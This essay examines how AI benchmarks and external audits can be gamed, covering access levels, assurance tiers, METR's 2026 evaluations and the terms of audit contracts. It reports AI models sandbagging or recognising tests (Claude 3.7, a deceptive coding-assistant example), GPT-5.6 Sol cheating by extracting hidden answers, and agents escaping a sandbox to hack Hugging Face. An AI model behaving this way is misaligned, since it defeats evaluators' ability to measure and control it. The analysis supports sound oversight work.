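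Scores are harder to exploit when they are based on decisions that people make for their own reasons. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores tools that suggest corrections to software by checking whether developers act on the suggestions. A vendor would have to influence thousands of developers to fake a high score. Flooding them with trivial suggestions doesn't help, since the ones they ignore lower the tool's precision. But the correlation between whether developers acted on a suggestion and whether it was valuable was only 0.688, so a tool could still gain from advice that is easy to accept but not very useful.

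### A different version for testers

Llama 4 also shows how a vendor can give the scorer one model and the public another. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 require the vendor to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it will sell. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public one. The vendor must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

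Arena could check that promise by having its users vote between the tested version and the public one. If the two are the same, each should win about half the time. With 400 votes, the standard error is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a 60 percent win rate for the tested version would be strong evidence of a switch. A small change in quality would be much harder to detect.

Other industries have had worse cases. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) lists smartphones that ran faster when they detected a common benchmark and Volkswagen diesel cars that cut their emissions only during tests. It also mentions HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during reviews but began rejecting them after a software update. Buying the printer anonymously in its first week wouldn't have revealed this, because HP had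 timed the change for several months later. AI vendors could do the same, so a scorer has to repeat its tests after launch.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently during a test even if its vendor gives the scorer the exact public version and wants an honest result. Rules about vendors' conduct won't solve this problem. Kovařík and colleagues describe a biology test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

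Something similar can happen without any reasoning. In an experiment with self-copying digital organisms, researchers wanted to keep the copying slow and measured its speed in certain test periods. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. This happened because selection favoured the organisms that passed the test, not because anyone designed them to behave that way.

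A safety score can be misleading if the AI system recognises when it is being tested. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its coding assistant is untrustworthy and would deliberately write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks. If such an assistant couldn't tell tests from real work, it would get through 1,000 tests undetected with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so passing them all would be strong evidence that the assistant is trustworthy. If it would recognise 90 percent of the tests and behave well in those, only the other 100 could expose it, and the chance that the assistant is untrustworthy would still be about 27 percent after it passed. If it would recognise every test, the chance would remain 50 percent.

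A model that recognises a test can also hide ability, as Claude 3.7 briefly planned to do, so recognition can raise or lower its score. Kovařík and colleagues judged in 2025 that models' awareness of their situation was noticeable but not yet impressive, and expected it to grow. Scorers can make tests look more like ordinary use, for example by building them from real requests. They can also check whether a model mentions a test in its working notes, although it might recognise one without writing that down.

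### What each defence costs

Held-out tests make it harder to train on the questions, but the vendor sees the questions as soon as the scorer sends them to the vendor's servers. The vendor doesn't get the answers, but it may be able to work some of them out, as with FrontierMath's withheld problems. The scorer can ask vendors not to keep the questions, but usually can't check whether they comply. Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Luck can still inflate the leader's score on a private test as much as on a public one.

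Writing fresh questions for each round limits the damage from a leak, but it is expensive and makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model gets 70 percent on one set and 73 on the next, the second set may just have been easier. The scorer can check by running older models on the new questions, but this adds to the cost and is impossible once a vendor has withdrawn those models. Arena gets new requests from its visitors for free, but many of them repeat or closely resemble earlier ones.

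A limit on submissions is easy to run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests allowing each vendor at most three private variants at a time. If a vendor tested only one batch, this would reduce the average boost that luck gives its best score from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. The vendor could test another batch the following month, so there should also be a limit on the total for each release. Vendors would lose some useful feedback, and Arena would have fewer tests to sell. A large vendor could also hire its own panel of voters, which a small one might not be able to afford.

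Anonymous purchase is the best defence against special versions. The scorer opens an ordinary account, pays the normal price and tests what customers get. But it has to give up the free usage from vendors that METR and others rely on, and it can't test a model before it goes on sale. A vendor might still recognise the scorer from thousands of exam-like questions arriving at once. Spreading them over several accounts and weeks would help, but buyers want scores on launch day. Anonymous purchase also doesn't prevent the model itself from recognising the questions.

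The most demanding proposal in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants. Readers could then see that a vendor had tried 27 versions and judge the winner accordingly. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models. It has a commercial interest in that policy because vendors pay for private tests, but the policy also keeps vendors' unfinished work from rivals. If LMArena published everything, some vendors would probably test elsewhere.

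One compromise is to publish the number of variants without their scores. If readers knew a vendor had tested 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, they could allow for up to about 18 points of luck in the winner's private score. Basing the public score only on votes cast after release would remove that luck without revealing anything. It would also require a few thousand new votes and delay the score when a high rank is most valuable to the vendor.

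Scorers can also make tiny gains less valuable by admitting that they can't separate close rivals. Arena now shows the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold, next to its exact rank. Xu and colleagues go further and group models into tiers, placing 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified in the top tier. A vendor with a model in that tier would gain little from a lucky half-point increase. But if buyers choose only from the top tier, the vendor whose model is just below it will have the strongest reason to cheat.

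## How much access scorers need, and what they give up to get it

A scorer that buys access to a model anonymously can test what customers get, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to find out how the model was trained, what it would do without its safeguards, or which other models the vendor uses internally. The vendor can attach conditions to that cooperation.

### What each kind of access can check

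*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next token. White-box access lets the scorer see everything inside the model and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, including source code, training data and the vendor's own test results.

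| Access | A claim the scorer can check | A claim the scorer can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The model refuses these 500 dangerous requests | No other wording would get past the refusals |
| Grey-box | The model would give this exact answer less than once in 10,000 tries | A little further training wouldn't bring out a hidden ability |
| White-box | A particular course of further training doesn't bring out that ability | The vendor ran every safety test its policy requires |
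| Outside-the-box | The vendor ran those tests and reported all the results | The model will behave well on requests nobody has tried |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box scorer would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A scorer that can read token probabilities can calculate the 1-in-10,000 rate directly. If the answer is four tokens long and the model gives each token in turn a probability of 0.1, the chance of the whole answer is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This works only for that exact wording, so the scorer still has to guess what to look for.

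Further training can help scorers work out why a model refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon. The model may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to refuse, and the two look much the same from outside. A short course of extra training can remove the refusals but is unlikely to add much knowledge of biology. If the model then gives good instructions, it probably had the knowledge already, and someone who stole the model could get the instructions by removing the refusals the same way.

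Some black-box access goes far beyond what a customer gets. The vendor can offer a version without safety training, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or reveal the model's full chain of thought. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classifies all of this as black-box access, because the scorer sees only inputs and outputs. It also classifies simple forms of further training as grey-box access, which Casper and colleagues do not. A scorer that reports "grey-box access" should therefore list what it was able to do.

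*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, which a description of the training process can't. That seems right, but the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A model may detect a test and behave differently, and a vendor may supply a special version for testing.

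### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on access, time and methods, which are meant to help readers judge how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; secret models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
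| 2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, interviews with staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
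| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels can expose mistakes but are weak against fraud, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The fourth level is for readers who assume that it is. One use Brundage and colleagues have in mind is an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which neither government would trust a company's unverified claims.

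In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable. They described it as the peak of current practice, and most evaluators had not reached it. They thought the second level could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets, and that the other two might be ready in 2027, though this was uncertain. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

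The cost estimates are very rough, but money doesn't look like the main obstacle at the lower levels. Under one proposal, a pooled fund would collect $10 million a year from a single large developer, enough to pay for at least 16 audits at the first level.

The higher levels examine the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about its developer. A company may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with wider permissions and fewer controls. It may also relax a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as if it were the whole.

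### What evaluators received in 2026

Outside evaluators had little time at the start of the year. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it already has, but has little time to design new ones or repeat those that fail for technical reasons. Over a longer window, though, the vendor may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may end up having tested a version that never went on sale.

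In April, the British AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on any request, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute couldn't verify the final configuration itself because its access came too early.

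METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire about its internal practices. METR (2026) used these to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

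METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond others in software and research work, partly because of the long-term trend in AI ability and partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. So even with unusually good access, an independent evaluator based its conclusion partly on the vendor's own figures.

METR also explained why better access to the model itself won't always be enough. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI could notice and report such behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, that could mean that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had learned to hide it. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't show which, because the evidence needed is in how the company trained and monitored the model. Reading the model's chain of thought may not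 settle the question either. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged the need for auditing techniques that go beyond chain of thought.

For some of its other work in 2026, METR had access to the companies' internal systems. For its Frontier Risk Report, the four participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it published a similar three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring, done with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

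These projects went further than the typical 2025 evaluation, but none quite met the conditions for the second level of assurance. The Frontier Risk Report was broad enough, but its assessment window lasted a month and it depended heavily on what the companies chose to tell METR. The monitoring reviews were deep but covered only one part of each company's defences.

Vendors' own documents can make it hard to see any of this. The summaries of two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, each describe METR's tests in one sentence. According to the June card, METR's results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that its new models remained well below its engineers in AI research. The later card, for Fable 5.1, uses nearly the same words. Neither sentence gives the length of the test or the versions METR could use, and "consistent with" could describe a thorough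 confirmation or a short test that happened to find nothing alarming.

### Who controls the report

The contracts for these tests are usually private and different each time. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence when an assessment happened, what it covered and what the evaluator published.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. All of that work was done under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had no right to reveal its findings outside the labs, so a developer that disliked the findings could have kept them to itself.

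The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were an improvement, since no company had the right to approve the final text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company could decide which of its own secrets METR could reveal, and until it gave that approval it could leave the project without its participation being announced. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so a buyer can't learn from the report which of them controls its agents best.

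When companies withdraw from an evaluation and the report doesn't mention it, an industry can look safer than it is, even if everything published is accurate. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at three. If two of those three withdraw before publication, readers see serious problems at one company out of eight, or 12.5 percent, when the true share is 30 percent.

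About a month after the report came out, METR accepted stricter terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Both sides understood informally that the review covered only confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. To its credit, METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and advised the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The change in terms shows that a good contract for one project doesn't guarantee a good one for the next.

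The vendor can also limit what the scorer investigates. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened that week, but an investigator looking for the causes would probably want to examine how OpenAI had trained the agents months earlier. METR later called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes.

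An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to accept such limits. METR names only five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments, so losing one would end its access to a large part of the industry. There is no public evidence that a developer has dropped METR over a harsh report, but the incentive exists even if none ever does.

Vendors could also make the average report milder without changing any evaluator's behaviour, by inviting gentle evaluators back more often than tough ones. Suppose there are ten of each, and after each round of reports vendors invite back 95 percent of the gentle evaluators and 70 percent of the tough ones. After four rounds, about eight gentle evaluators and two tough ones are left, and the average report is much milder than it was at the start.

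### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. This became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and gave no further details.

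The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it in his work with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

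The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Someone can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whatever the true reason for the firings, employees who aren't sure which conversation with METR could end their careers will probably say less. That would weaken any audit at the second level or above, because the auditor is supposed to learn from interviews how the company really makes decisions.

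### The vendors' case

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment but wants developers to decide when it happens and how deep it goes. It argues that few organisations can do the work both rigorously and securely. Without technical standards, two assessors may design their tests so differently that nobody can compare the results. The Forum also regards outside assessment as a supplement to internal testing, because a company's own staff know its systems best.

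Vendors have secrets worth protecting. Charnock and colleagues explain that a scorer with access to token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Someone who finds a way around the safeguards has information that criminals would want, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several labs may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up skilled employees' time, often just before a launch.

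The Forum is sceptical about how much outside testing can establish. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, may be impossible without access to trade secrets, and won't give identical results because models vary from run to run. A reviewer who reads documents learns how the company designed its safeguards, but not necessarily how they work under stress. These limits are real, but several come from too little access, so they are better reasons to let the reviewer test the safeguards than to keep the reviewer out. The Forum acknowledges that repeating tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original procedure.

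In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also show that a vendor can give deep access without handing anything over, through what they call de facto white-box access. The scorer can run any analysis on the model, but the model stays on the vendor's computers and the scorer can't copy it. This allows every other technique on their list that full white-box access allows. Checking the source code or training data still requires outside-the-box access.

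Evaluators can reduce the remaining risk of leaks by restricting what their own staff know. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. But this leaves fewer colleagues who can question the work before publication.

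The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer quickly. If ten developers each wanted a several-month audit this year, there might not be enough qualified people to do the work. But people learn auditing mainly by doing it, so if developers waited for the field to mature before giving auditors access, it would stay small.

### Better terms

A standard contract would help with several of these problems. If every evaluator asked for the same minimum period, the same model versions and the same right to see the chain of thought, a vendor couldn't get easier terms by switching evaluators. Charnock and colleagues add that common standards would save negotiating time, which matters when the whole test lasts a week. Existing standards are vague about access, and AEF-1 calls only for "sufficient technical access". Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes, with black-box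 access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

The contract should also let the evaluator publish its conclusions. The vendor could have, say, ten days to mark trade secrets and correct errors, and an independent mediator could settle disagreements about what counts as a secret. Most conclusions could still be published after this review. For example, the evaluator could report that it found a serious weakness in the monitoring of internal agents. That would reveal very little to an attacker, even if the evidence had to stay private.

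Readers also need to know when something is missing. METR now opens some reports with a statement on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. This is sensible and takes little effort, but METR decides what counts as important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed from the Frontier Risk Report without any note in the text. The same statement could also list any access the evaluator requested but didn't get.

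Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. How much to infer depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose 20 percent of companies have a serious problem to hide. Of those, 80 percent refuse a particular request, while 30 percent of the others refuse it to protect trade secrets. The chance that a company that refuses has a serious problem is then

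(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 percent.

Suppose 20 percent of companies have something to hide, and 80 percent of those refuse to give scorers access, as do 30 percent of honest companies. A refusal then doubles the probability that a company is hiding something to 40 percent, but the company is still more likely to be honest. If a safer way to grant access cut refusals by honest companies to 5 percent, that probability would rise to 80 percent. Protecting trade secrets therefore helps the public as well as the vendor, because companies can no longer cite them as a reason to refuse.

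On-site review is currently the most practical way to do this. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for the Hugging Face investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Companies planning a merger do something similar when they let a small separate team read a rival's records in an isolated "clean room". But a visiting evaluator has to work on the vendor's machines, which could let the vendor watch the tests and prepare for them next time. Secure computing hardware may eventually hide each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the British institute have tried this with the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

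Evaluators whom no vendor has invited need legal protection. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards, even to warn the public, may violate the vendor's terms of use and lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith research and auditing that protects only people who follow established best practice. They want it drawn narrowly so that victims of a careless audit can still sue. This sensible limit makes the proposal quite different from the FRONTIER Act, which would give licensed verifiers near-total immunity over catastrophes.

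A safe harbour would make evaluators less afraid of vendors and place almost no burden on a well-behaved vendor. But it protects only the testing outsiders can already do, mostly black-box testing of released products, and gives them no additional access. A vendor can also decline to sign a standard contract or host a review, unless a law or a large customer makes access a condition of doing business.
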